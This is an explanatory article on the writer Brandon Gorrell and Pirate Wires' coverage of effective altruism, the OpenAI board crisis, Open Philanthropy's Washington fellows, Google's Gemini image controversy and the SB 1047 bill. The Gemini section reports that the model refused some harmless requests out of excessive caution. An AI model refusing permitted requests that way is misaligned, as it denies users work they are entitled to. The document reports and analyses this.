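# Brandon Gorrell's writing on effective altruism and the politics of AI safety

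## Who Gorrell is and how his newsletter presented technology, to February 2024

Brandon Gorrell is an American writer and editor who became managing editor of Pirate Wires, an online publication on technology, politics and culture. From April 2023 he edited its science newsletter, The White Pill. In July 2024 he published an article alleging a conflict of interest behind SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.

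AI safety is research and policy work intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from people losing control of them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it gives priority to catastrophic risk from AI. A large share of the money for EA and AI safety groups has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Techno-optimists believe that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that governments should seldom slow it. Some of them call people who expect catastrophe from AI "doomers" and people who want slower development "decels", short for decelerationists. Both words are hostile, and people often use them interchangeably, though someone can expect catastrophe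 and still oppose a pause, or want a pause because of concerns about jobs and copyright.

### The poet and the editor

Gorrell first published as Brandon Scott Gorrell. The Poetry Foundation's *Brandon Scott Gorrell* describes him as a poet, novelist and blogger, born in 1984, who writes accessible prose poems about alienation, sex and identity. Muumuu House, a small press founded by the novelist Tao Lin, published his first collection, *During My Nervous Breakdown I Want to Have a Biographer Present*, in 2009. *Tao Lin vs Ben Brooks* (Hammond, 2013) calls Lin a "veteran and figurehead" of alt lit. Alt lit was a loose scene of young writers who published online and borrowed the flat tone of chats and emails. According to The Rumpus' *Muumuu House* (2009), the press ran Gmail chats and selections from Twitter on its website alongside fiction and poetry. The article also lists a second book,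 *The Brandon Book Crisis*, edited by Lin and Gorrell.

Gorrell was already writing about technology in his poetry. The Rumpus' review *Poems for the Gmail Generation* (2009) describes stanzas with timestamps and a speaker who keeps refreshing an inbox that has no new messages. Myspace and Facebook don't ease the speaker's anxiety, and they add new reasons to feel lonely. Gorrell then moved into online magazine work. Electric Literature's *Six Writers You May Have Read Online*, an account of a Muumuu House reading in New York, identifies him as a writer and editor at Thought Catalog, a site for personal essays. In 2011, a contributor to the literary blog HTMLGiant wrote that he had produced more than a hundred articles for Thought Catalog.

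There is good evidence that the poet and the editor are the same man, though it rests on a matching name. After Twitter published the code of its recommendation algorithm on March 31, 2023, Pirate Wires ran an explainer, *Twitter Open Sourcing Its Algorithm, Explained*, under the byline Brandon Gorrell. A few days later the publication's founder, Mike Solana, listed the explainer in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* and credited it to "Brandon Scott Gorrell", the name on the poetry books. The Poetry Foundation's note describes the poet as a freelancer in Seattle and does not mention Pirate Wires.

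Gorrell's poems about loneliness and the internet are thin evidence that he had changed his mind about technology by the time he was editing a newsletter of good news about it. An anxious speaker in a poem isn't a position on technology policy, and a person can dislike Myspace and still look forward to fusion power.

By September 2023, *The White Pill*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, listed Gorrell as managing editor of Pirate Wires. It is unclear whether he still has the job. Wikipedia's article *Pirate Wires* names five editors, citing Pirate Wires's own list of writers from September 2025, and Gorrell is not among them. In March 2026, the hosts of the Lions of Liberty Network's *TLPP* (2026) introduced their guest, Harris Sockel, as lead editor, but a publication can have both a lead editor and a managing editor.

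### Pirate Wires and its stake in AI policy

Pirate Wires began as a single newsletter that Solana wrote in the summer of 2020 because he was angry about the state of San Francisco and how national newspapers covered it. He later hired writers and editors, left the newsletter platform Substack (in which he is an investor) and opened a separate website. In his launch letter, *Welcome to Pirate Wires*, Solana complained that advertising pushes writers toward whatever social media algorithms reward, and proposed a paywall as the solution. He later listed the company's newsletters in a statement of aims: The Industry, on the technology business; Dolores Park, on San Francisco politics; the flagship, with Solana's own letters; and The White Pill, "our optimistic, aspirational science and technology vertical".

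Solana is also a vice president at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded, where he works on community and brand and directs the firm's content, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Mike Solana*. Founders Fund and Thiel also put money into the newsletter, according to Wikipedia's *Pirate Wires*. The same article reports that Christopher Beam of *The Atlantic* raised the question of Silicon Valley's influence in October 2024, and that Solana maintained Pirate Wires was fully independent. *Politico* called the site libertarian-leaning and *The Guardian* called it conservative, while Trae Stephens of Founders Fund preferred "techno-optimistic".

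The bearing of all this on AI regulation is fairly simple. A venture firm makes its money when shares in young technology companies gain value. A law that adds audits, legal liability or delay to the building of AI models can reduce that value. It can also raise the value of a large company whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so a technology investor won't oppose every rule. But an investor's employee who edits coverage of AI bills has a stake in what happens to them. Subscriptions weaken the pull of advertisers and do nothing about this one. (They haven't removed the advertisers either. In December 2024 Pirate Wires disclosed, in a story about the betting company Kalshi, that Kalshi's rival Polymarket was an advertiser.)

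Solana has also been open about wanting influence. In a May 2026 notice for a writer to cover the philosophy of AI, Solana offered recruits "outsize influence over the tech industry and the White House". All this is a reason to check the articles, though it doesn't make any particular one false. The same reasoning applies to the AI safety researcher whose company shares Gorrell wrote about in July 2024.

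### Solana's quarrel with the doomers

The publication's position on AI risk in 2023 came from Solana, and it was more mixed than the jokes around it suggest. He stated it most fully in early April 2023, just after *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued for many years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. He wrote that governments should enforce the halt and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

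Solana replied with several arguments of uneven strength, the first about motive. He wrote that fear of AI had become a way to look clever among technology people, and that "we're all going to die" meant, roughly, "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it". That may be true of some of them, but it only explains why a person might repeat the claim, not whether the claim is correct.

He also appealed to revealed preferences, the beliefs that people's conduct shows. If Yudkowsky's followers really thought that engineers down the street were about to end the world, he argued, they would do something drastic, but instead they went on podcasts. Solana compared them to opponents of abortion who call it murder but never take up arms. A sincere believer could still reject violence as wrong and damaging to the cause, so the inference is weak. Faulting Yudkowsky's side for its moderation is also in some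 tension with the essay's main complaint, that Yudkowsky was too extreme. The argument was still in use in 2026, when a segment of Sockel's appearance on the Lions of Liberty Network was titled "why the scaremongers won't go full prepper".

Solana's historical example is better. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior colleague, argued that even a tiny chance of this was reason to stop. The work went on, and the world got nuclear power. Solana acknowledged that this was a single anecdote, but added that believers in an imminent AI apocalypse had none. He left out that Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself. Nobody in 2023 had a comparable calculation for advanced AI, so nobody could show that it would cause a catastrophe or rule one out.

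Solana also made concessions in the same essay, though they are easy to miss among the insults. He wrote that AI carries "a great deal of risk", and agreed with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced system would be too intelligent to predict and that building something fundamentally incomprehensible seemed dangerous and stupid. He wanted much more transparency from AI companies, and said he would change his mind if someone showed him real evidence of an impending disaster. In another letter, *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, Solana held that the AI of the day was nowhere near advanced enough to bring about either heaven or hell, and complained that nobody in the field had a coherent plan for it beyond building it. So he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI was risky, but disagreed about the timing, the evidence and the remedy.

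Eight weeks after the April essay, the other side published a statement that was harder to dismiss. It came out on May 30, 2023 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* names "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

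Altman's signature matters to Solana's case because Solana had objected in April that Yudkowsky had no special insight into what OpenAI's engineers were building and was playing with the same chatbot as everyone else. Nobody could say that of OpenAI's own chief executive. But the statement contains no argument, probability or date. Its organizers wanted to make it widely known that serious people took the danger seriously, which a list of names can do without showing that those people are right.

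Solana's response went out on Friday, June 2, under the title "The Boy Who Cried Extinction". The title likens the signatories to the boy who cried wolf, which fits Solana's argument in April that the alarm was premature and was hurting the credibility of the people raising it. The fable ends with a real wolf, so the comparison suits his view better than a flat denial would, given what he had already conceded about risk. In the same mailing, he said that his own letter would arrive every other Friday and The White Pill every Saturday morning.

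### The White Pill

Gorrell's newsletter, The White Pill, was less than two months old at that point. Its name comes from internet slang, in which a "black pill" is a dose of despair and a "white pill" a dose of hope. Pirate Wires sent out the first issue on April 15, 2023, less than two weeks after Solana's essay on Yudkowsky. The introduction refers to Gorrell in the third person, so a colleague probably wrote it. The writer promised readers a weekly collection of links on technology, physics, space and medicine, and never any "depressing doomerism, culture war bullshit, or clown links". The writer said there was only so much "bomb the data centers" a man could take, but conceded that the "doomers do need to be given space, and faced". Other parts of Pirate Wires would do that, and The White Pill would be a rest from it.

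The newsletter kept to the plan. In one complete issue and the introductions to ten others, published between that first issue and February 2024, the main subject is space. The issue of August 5, 2023 reported on a new nuclear reactor in Georgia, and the next, on August 12, led with Gorrell's interview with the planetary scientist Phil Metzger about industry on the Moon. Neither introduction mentions any coverage of AI. In others AI is a minor topic: an AI-powered exhibit at the Museum of Modern Art in July, robot pilots in August, facial recognition for pets in September. Reletter also lists River Page, Nick Russo and the fusion enthusiast Owen Lewis as writers, so Gorrell may not have written a given paragraph, although Pirate Wires credits him alone for at least one issue, the 26th.

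Pirate Wires sent Issue 8 on June 3, 2023, four days after the CAIS statement and one day after Solana's reply. The lead story was a NASA press conference on unidentified aerial phenomena. On AI, the introduction previews "some really cool AI products", newly on sale, and mentions the "bizarre chagrin of haters" at their arrival. In April Solana had used "haters" for AI critics in general, including Yudkowsky. Here it refers to people who scoff at new products, which people do for many reasons, and calling their chagrin bizarre doesn't answer any of them. The introduction doesn't mention extinction, though the heads of AI companies were talking about it that week.

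Issue 21, "Teach Kids GPT" (September 2, 2023), goes furthest toward a recommendation. In its introduction, Pirate Wires advocated teaching children to use GPT and noted that more school districts had begun to do so. Gorrell had used GPT-4 for his own work that March, about two weeks after OpenAI released it, and told readers at the end of his Twitter explainer that the model had drafted some parts of the article. The dispute over teaching children to use language models is about cheating, accuracy and what children learn, so a parent could support the teaching and still think that AI laboratories need outside inspection.

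A month later the newsletter came closest to the concerns of AI safety, though Gorrell apparently didn't treat them as such. In the introduction to issue 26, *The Possibility of a Warp Drive Narrows*, he promised to "open the LLM black box". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It is called a black box because its makers can see what goes in and what comes out but don't know how the model turns one into the other. Research into this question is called interpretability. Many researchers do it for safety reasons, since a developer who can't tell why a model does something will struggle to predict what it will do next. Solana had expressed the same worry in April, that people were building something they did not understand. Gorrell put the item under engineering and computing, between items on warp drives and Neuralink implants.

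In Issue 30, published in November 2023 just after OpenAI's first developer conference, Pirate Wires covered AI in several short items at the end of a section that opens with a Japanese fusion reactor. Gorrell picked out two programs from the conference, one that narrates sports videos and another that turns a rough sketch of a web page into code. He called it cool that paying ChatGPT users could now build custom versions of the chatbot from their own files and share them, and he linked to a list of useful ones. He also liked how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, drew on relevant tweets, which reminded him of adding "reddit" to a Google search, "but better".

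Gorrell shows some skepticism in the issue about whether a gadget is any good. The start-up Humane had just shown a wearable AI pin, and he granted that some of the mockery it received was reasonable before defending one feature, a display that the device projects onto the wearer's palm. The item that most invites a question about risk reported that two AI systems had negotiated a non-disclosure agreement within minutes, with no human involved until a lawyer signed it. Gorrell called this a first for artificial intelligence, but he did not discuss who would answer for a bad clause or what else people might hand over to AI on the same terms.

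The same issue has a regular feature called the White Pill Investment Index, a list of companies that had recently raised money. Gorrell drew the deals from the database PitchBook and from contact with the companies themselves. Issue 30 lists nine, ranging from $1 million for a humanoid robot meant to keep elderly people company to $29.36 million for a maker of low-flying imaging satellites. Given who is behind Pirate Wires, the feature might have been expected to promote Founders Fund's holdings, but none of the nine entries names the firm, though two leave some or all of the investors undisclosed. The index shows that the newsletter presents technology from the viewpoint of someone wondering what to invest in.

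In the greeting of the newsletter's 40th issue, on February 10, 2024, Pirate Wires offered "developments at the frontier of space, science, engineering, AI, and more". The first issue's list of subjects had not mentioned AI by name. The 40th issue's greeting made no recommendation about AI and did not respond to fears of it.

Gorrell's choice of subject matter in these issues shouldn't be read as an argument that AI is safe. An editor with a rule against doomerism would have run the sports narrator, the talking robot and the custom chatbots whether or not AI was on course to do enormous harm, because all of them were real and fun. Their inclusion therefore can't help a reader judge the danger. To argue for safety, Gorrell would have had to take a specific claim, such as that developers cannot predict what a more capable model will do, and give reasons to think it false or manageable, which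 he doesn't do in issue 30.

A defender could reply that newspapers also select, favouring bad news, and that people who read both get a fairer picture. That is partly right, at least for people who do read both. Pirate Wires now describes The White Pill, which has gone from weekly to occasional, as being for people "in need of doomscrolling rehab". Pirate Wires was promising to lift readers' mood, and the newsletter seems to have done that. Because of this focus, Solana was the first at Pirate Wires to argue with effective altruism in the winter of 2023–24, when the crisis on OpenAI's board made the movement front-page news.

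## The OpenAI board, effective altruists in Washington and Google Gemini, November 2023 to March 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the directors suggested that he had been "less than candid" with them but didn't say about what. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, announced that it was hiring both men, and at least 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Within a week Altman was back as chief executive, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were off the board.

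Solana wrote Pirate Wires's main accounts of the OpenAI firing and of the uproar over Google's image generator three months later. There is no known article under Gorrell's byline on either affair or on EA money in Washington, so Solana's opinions on them shouldn't be read as Gorrell's. A month after the firing, Pirate Wires promised "a rare instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky enjoying AI" in an unsigned introduction to the 34th White Pill, but didn't mention the OpenAI board there.

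### The "cult" on OpenAI's board

In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published on November 22, Solana blamed "a handful of decel cult members" who, he wrote, had taken over the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and tried to cripple the company to save the world from an evil machine god. His theory depends on the company's odd structure, in which the nonprofit's directors held no shares in the business and so had nothing to lose by wrecking it. He argued that their motive was therefore status among other effective altruists, hardly any of whom ranked higher than Yudkowsky.

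Earlier in the same essay, though, Solana accused at least three of the directors of having conflicts of interest. Adam D'Angelo, the founder of Quora, had a product that competed with OpenAI's. Toner and McCauley had ties to Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. These conflicts are hard to reconcile with Solana's claim that the board had no economic motive at all. He could have argued instead that different directors had different motives.

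Toner and McCauley did have ties to EA. Both had worked in the movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Solana added that both advised a British institute on AI governance and that McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, which links her to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Roberts (2023) also saw a pattern. Two days before Solana, *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* had compared the crisis to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried.

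But Toner and McCauley were only two of the board's six members. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote to remove Altman, so the two women needed both D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Solana called D'Angelo the "lone, arguably sane board member", although D'Angelo also sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which was a closer business tie to Moskovitz than any Solana alleged for Toner or McCauley. Solana wondered whether the others had used the language of EA to persuade Sutskever.

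Sutskever's testimony suggests otherwise. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it first-hand, so the memo doesn't prove that Altman lied. But it does show that an OpenAI founder with no known role in the EA movement had his own management reasons for wanting Altman gone.

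Toner's stated reason was similar. She said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. McCauley said even less. Solana quoted a message from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, saying that the firing followed a breakdown in communication and was not a response to malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Solana summarized this as "Sam was a bad texter". But the message is awkward for Solana too, because if the directors weren't acting over safety, they weren't trying to stop the machine god either. Lightcap was not a director and may not have known their reasons, but in March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board had hired, also attributed the firing to a loss of trust and not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that Altman's conduct had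 not required his removal. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* had presented this investigation as a possible threat to his return.

One of Solana's charges has held up better. He cited a *New York Times* report that Toner had told an OpenAI executive that the company's destruction would fulfill her mission as a director, and Sutskever testified in 2025 that she had said something close to this. Solana took it as proof that she was crazy, which it would be in an ordinary company. But a nonprofit whose purpose is that AI should benefit humanity can in principle decide that its own subsidiary is getting in the way, and OpenAI's founders chose the structure partly to allow for that. Toner gave the staff no evidence that the subsidiary was getting in the way, however, so they had little reason to accept the risk to their jobs.

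Some people close to EA drew nearly the opposite lesson from Solana's. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Salter's (2023) *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, complained that EA had tried to "play politics" with Altman. He said effective altruists had lent Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, had then mostly refrained from criticizing him, and had finally sprung a surprise attack. Toner had even apologized for mild criticism of OpenAI in an academic paper. (Solana described the same paper as a public attack on the company.) On this view, the directors were too deferential and then used bad tactics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that EA is a cult.

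Solana's ending is better than his theory. He asked why people who loved start-ups had cheered for Microsoft, and how one giant corporation's control of the technology would affect censorship and competition. He thought Microsoft was probably still preferable to the "Rationalist" board, but suspected that his own side had become a cult too. An October 2022 email from the Musk lawsuit, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, gives some support to the worry about competition. In it, Altman told OpenAI's board that a proposed step would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

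### The fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy mattered to Solana because it connected two directors to a rival company. A month before the firing, Brendan Bordelon of Politico had reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

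In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2.9 million for a first group of fellows, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the program and paid the salaries. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits to pay people working in Congress or federal agencies, so an office gets a technology specialist without paying for one. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

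Far more money went directly to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government, got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

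Bordelon also came closest to showing the network at work in his reporting on RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at another funder, the Omidyar Network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said Alstott made the request because the draft wasn't final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

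The funders and Horizon denied steering anyone. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows and also funded people who didn't share its fears. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that somewhat complicates these denials. It invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy. The Senate offices that answered said their senators made the decisions, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

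The grants bought access. A fellow who understands AI, in an office where nobody else does, will probably affect what the senator reads and whom the senator meets. Zwetsloot agreed that Congress was short of such people and said he hoped it would one day employ enough of its own. But Bordelon did not identify a bill that a senator changed because of a fellow, and Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow had worked on the licensing plan. It is also hard to tell from a grant whether the money changed anyone's opinion. Funders look for people who already agree with them, and Matheny would presumably have worried about AI and pathogens without the $15.5 million. In that case the money helped spread opinions that people already held, which is the same kind of influence that every foundation with a policy program has. The complaint about disclosure is easier to sustain. David Skaggs,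 a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted it made clear where the fellows were coming from, and that seems right whatever one thinks about AI.

The critics also alleged a commercial motive, a charge that David Sacks later made more broadly from the White House. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a member of its staff sat on Anthropic's board. The critics argued that licensing would protect both companies from smaller rivals. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only the rich companies that build them. He was right about start-ups that make small models, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for compliance before it had OpenAI's revenue. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had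 publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

This charge is also hard to reconcile with Solana's. In October critics accused the EA network of protecting OpenAI, and in November of trying to destroy it. Both charges could be true of different people, but then it makes little sense to say the network has one purpose. The critics also wanted different things. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher whom Bordelon quoted, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and she wanted AI companies to face rules about those harms. Solana wanted as few rules as possible, and he despised the kind of work on bias that Raji thought Congress was neglecting.

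### Gemini and the other kind of safety

Google had been trying to prevent bias when its chatbot, Gemini, started producing images of Black Nazis. Google had added a tool for making pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting images of America's founders, Vikings and German soldiers of 1943 in which hardly anyone was white. Google stopped the feature on February 22.

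Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation the next day. Gemini generated its pictures with a separate model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature so that requests for football players, or for a person walking a dog, would show people of various ethnicities. The tuning didn't exclude requests where this variety was clearly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. The tuning explains the soldiers, and the excessive caution explains at least some of the refusals to draw white people.

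Raghavan didn't explain how the system worked, but Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* described much of it, based on interviews with unnamed employees. When a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. Google had trained this model on examples that a third model had generated from a diversity policy several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image generator then checked the new wording against rules on subjects such as self-harm, drew what it described, and checked the result. The generator could therefore get history wrong even when it followed its instructions, because the smaller model had changed the user's request. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also blamed rewritten prompts,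 and argued for looser guardrails.

Solana had drawn his first conclusions from less evidence in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, published on February 21. He blamed a type of "woke 'AI safety expert'" who finds human reality dangerous, and guessed correctly that Google was adding hidden text to users' requests. He complained that nobody outside the AI companies knew what data or secret instructions shaped their products' answers. He disliked regulation but wanted some "ground floor norms", perhaps including disclosure of the hidden prompts. Above all, he wanted new companies to be free to compete, because he thought having one manipulative AI would be worse than having five.

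By the following week, after talking to Google's staff, Solana had changed his explanation. He now wrote that "woke lunacy" was only a symptom and that the real trouble was a company with nobody in charge. According to people close to the project, the team had known about the problem before launch. The employees he spoke to weren't a random sample, because he had appealed for them in *Google's AI Disaster Continues* and unhappy people are more likely to respond. But Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, heard much the same about the company's culture from former employees. Google's leaders offered little defense. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had confirmed the authenticity of a letter in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the bias unacceptable. Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work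 on* (2024) quoted Brin, the company's co-founder, as saying that Google had "definitely messed up".

The Australian Academy of the Humanities objected that conservative commentators had seized on technical inaccuracies as proof of an ideological plot. This is persuasive about Gemini's racially diverse Nazis, which no advocate of diversity would have asked for and which a rule applied without thought explains well. It is less persuasive about a pattern Solana reported from his own and other users' tests, in which Gemini diversified white historical settings but not Black, Asian or Native American ones. A rule that merely lacked exceptions should also have produced some white Zulu warriors. If the tests were representative, someone had built the rule to diversify only white settings, and Raghavan didn't address that.

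None of this had much to do with effective altruism, and Solana's three Gemini articles don't mention it. People at AI companies use "safety" for at least two kinds of work. One deals with what a product says and shows, such as slurs, self-harm, stereotypes and pictures of real people. The other deals with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. The people who do the two kinds of work often dislike each other. Solana had drawn this distinction himself in *Robots are Racist*, in April 2023, when he separated Yudkowsky's rationalists from "AI ethicists" such as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who attacked an open letter calling for a pause in AI training even though she also wanted the work stopped. He also conceded that Yudkowsky had written more cogently about AI risk than almost anyone.

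Gorrell was less careful afterwards. In the OpenAI essay he predicted that, now the decels had lost, Altman's "censorship" would fade and the "AI safety wheels" would come off, as though the same people had wanted both the censorship and the safety measures. A reader who saw the phrase "AI safety expert" three months later, in an article about Black founding fathers, could easily have assumed it meant the people who had fired Altman.

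The two problems need different remedies. If Google had published Gemini's hidden instructions, users could have seen why it drew Vikings the way it did, but not whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. Finding that out requires testing the model itself, and a tester looking only for catastrophic dangers could have passed Gemini in February 2024 without checking how it drew Vikings.

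## The July 2024 article on a conflict of interest behind SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and pay outsiders to check that they had done what they promised. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and by July it was moving through the Assembly. Pirate Wires published Gorrell's article about the bill on July 19.

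### What the bill required that month

Gorrell was writing about the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the numbers of operations but not the $100 million.

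No model was yet that large. Two days before Gorrell's article, Pirate Wires ran Sanjana Friedman's explainer *California's Controversial AI Bill*, which put the biggest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half the threshold. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth. Friedman expected several models to cross the threshold within a year or so, because the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold annually.

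Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Each year a senior officer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

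From January 1, 2028, the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board, would review the certifications, publish summaries and issue guidance, including on how to conduct the audits. The state attorney general would enforce the law.

### Gorrell's chain of claims

In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) argued that Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, could profit from a law his organization had helped to write. Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, and CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which Gorrell said wrote the bill "in all but name." The bill would create a market for compliance tools, and Gray Swan, an AI security company that Hendrycks had co-founded, had just launched two products that might suit that market. Hendrycks therefore stood to gain money,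 and also power over what counts as a safe model.

The article's account of the early steps relies on a May podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel. In the passages Pirate Wires quotes, Calvin said that CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting it. CAIS wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. Wiener had already published a statement of intent, and he asked CAIS and the other co-sponsors to help add detail to it.

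Calvin later told Pirate Wires that CAIS had created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor", and the second of the article's two editor's notes revised the sequence in response. The note is a little muddled, because Calvin, as quoted, put the request to co-sponsor before the fund existed, while the revised article puts it afterwards. But in both versions Wiener made the first approach, which is different from a company seeking out a legislator who will create customers for it.

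The evidence that the fund wrote the bill is weaker. Calvin said in the same interview that the fund gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Gorrell dismissed this as possibly "an issue of semantics" and pointed out that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defense of the bill and testified for it on July 2. Those facts show that Hendrycks understood the bill and wanted it to pass, but not that he drafted it. Gorrell's claim has later support from Goldman (2024), who wrote in the Fortune article *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played a big role in the drafting, but didn't say which parts were his.

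Other people clearly wrote some of the bill. It had two more co-sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the nonprofit came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

A bigger problem for Gorrell's argument is that the compulsory audit came from the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a March version in which the state would accredit outside certifiers, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called that scheme "optional" when it made audits mandatory in June. The sponsors may have encouraged the change in private, but if they had written the bill to sell audits, it is odd that they left them optional for four months. The March version did already include the duty to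 test models, which would matter more than audits to a company that sells testing tools.

This history probably also explains the article's other editor's note, a correction. Gorrell had originally written that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors. That was close to the truth in June, when the bill required auditors to have state accreditation, but legislators deleted that requirement on July 3, sixteen days before he published. The mistake mattered to his argument because a company with friends in a state office has an advantage if that office picks the auditors, whereas under the July text each developer would pick its own.

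Gorrell also brought in effective altruism, noting that CAIS had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he loosely called the movement's "philanthropy arm". VentureBeat reported in 2023 that more than 90% of CAIS's funding came via Open Philanthropy, and Friedman named the same grant-maker as the Action Fund's main source of money. The grants help explain how CAIS could afford to lobby, but Gorrell doesn't allege that Open Philanthropy owned any of Gray Swan, so they don't support the charge that Hendrycks would make money.

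### How a developer would prepare for its audit

Hendrycks had answered the charge before Gorrell published, because other people were already making it online that week. He wrote on July 17 that the audits in the bill were closer to those done by the accounting firm PwC, which check whether a company did what it said it would, than to audits that check whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits in the bill.

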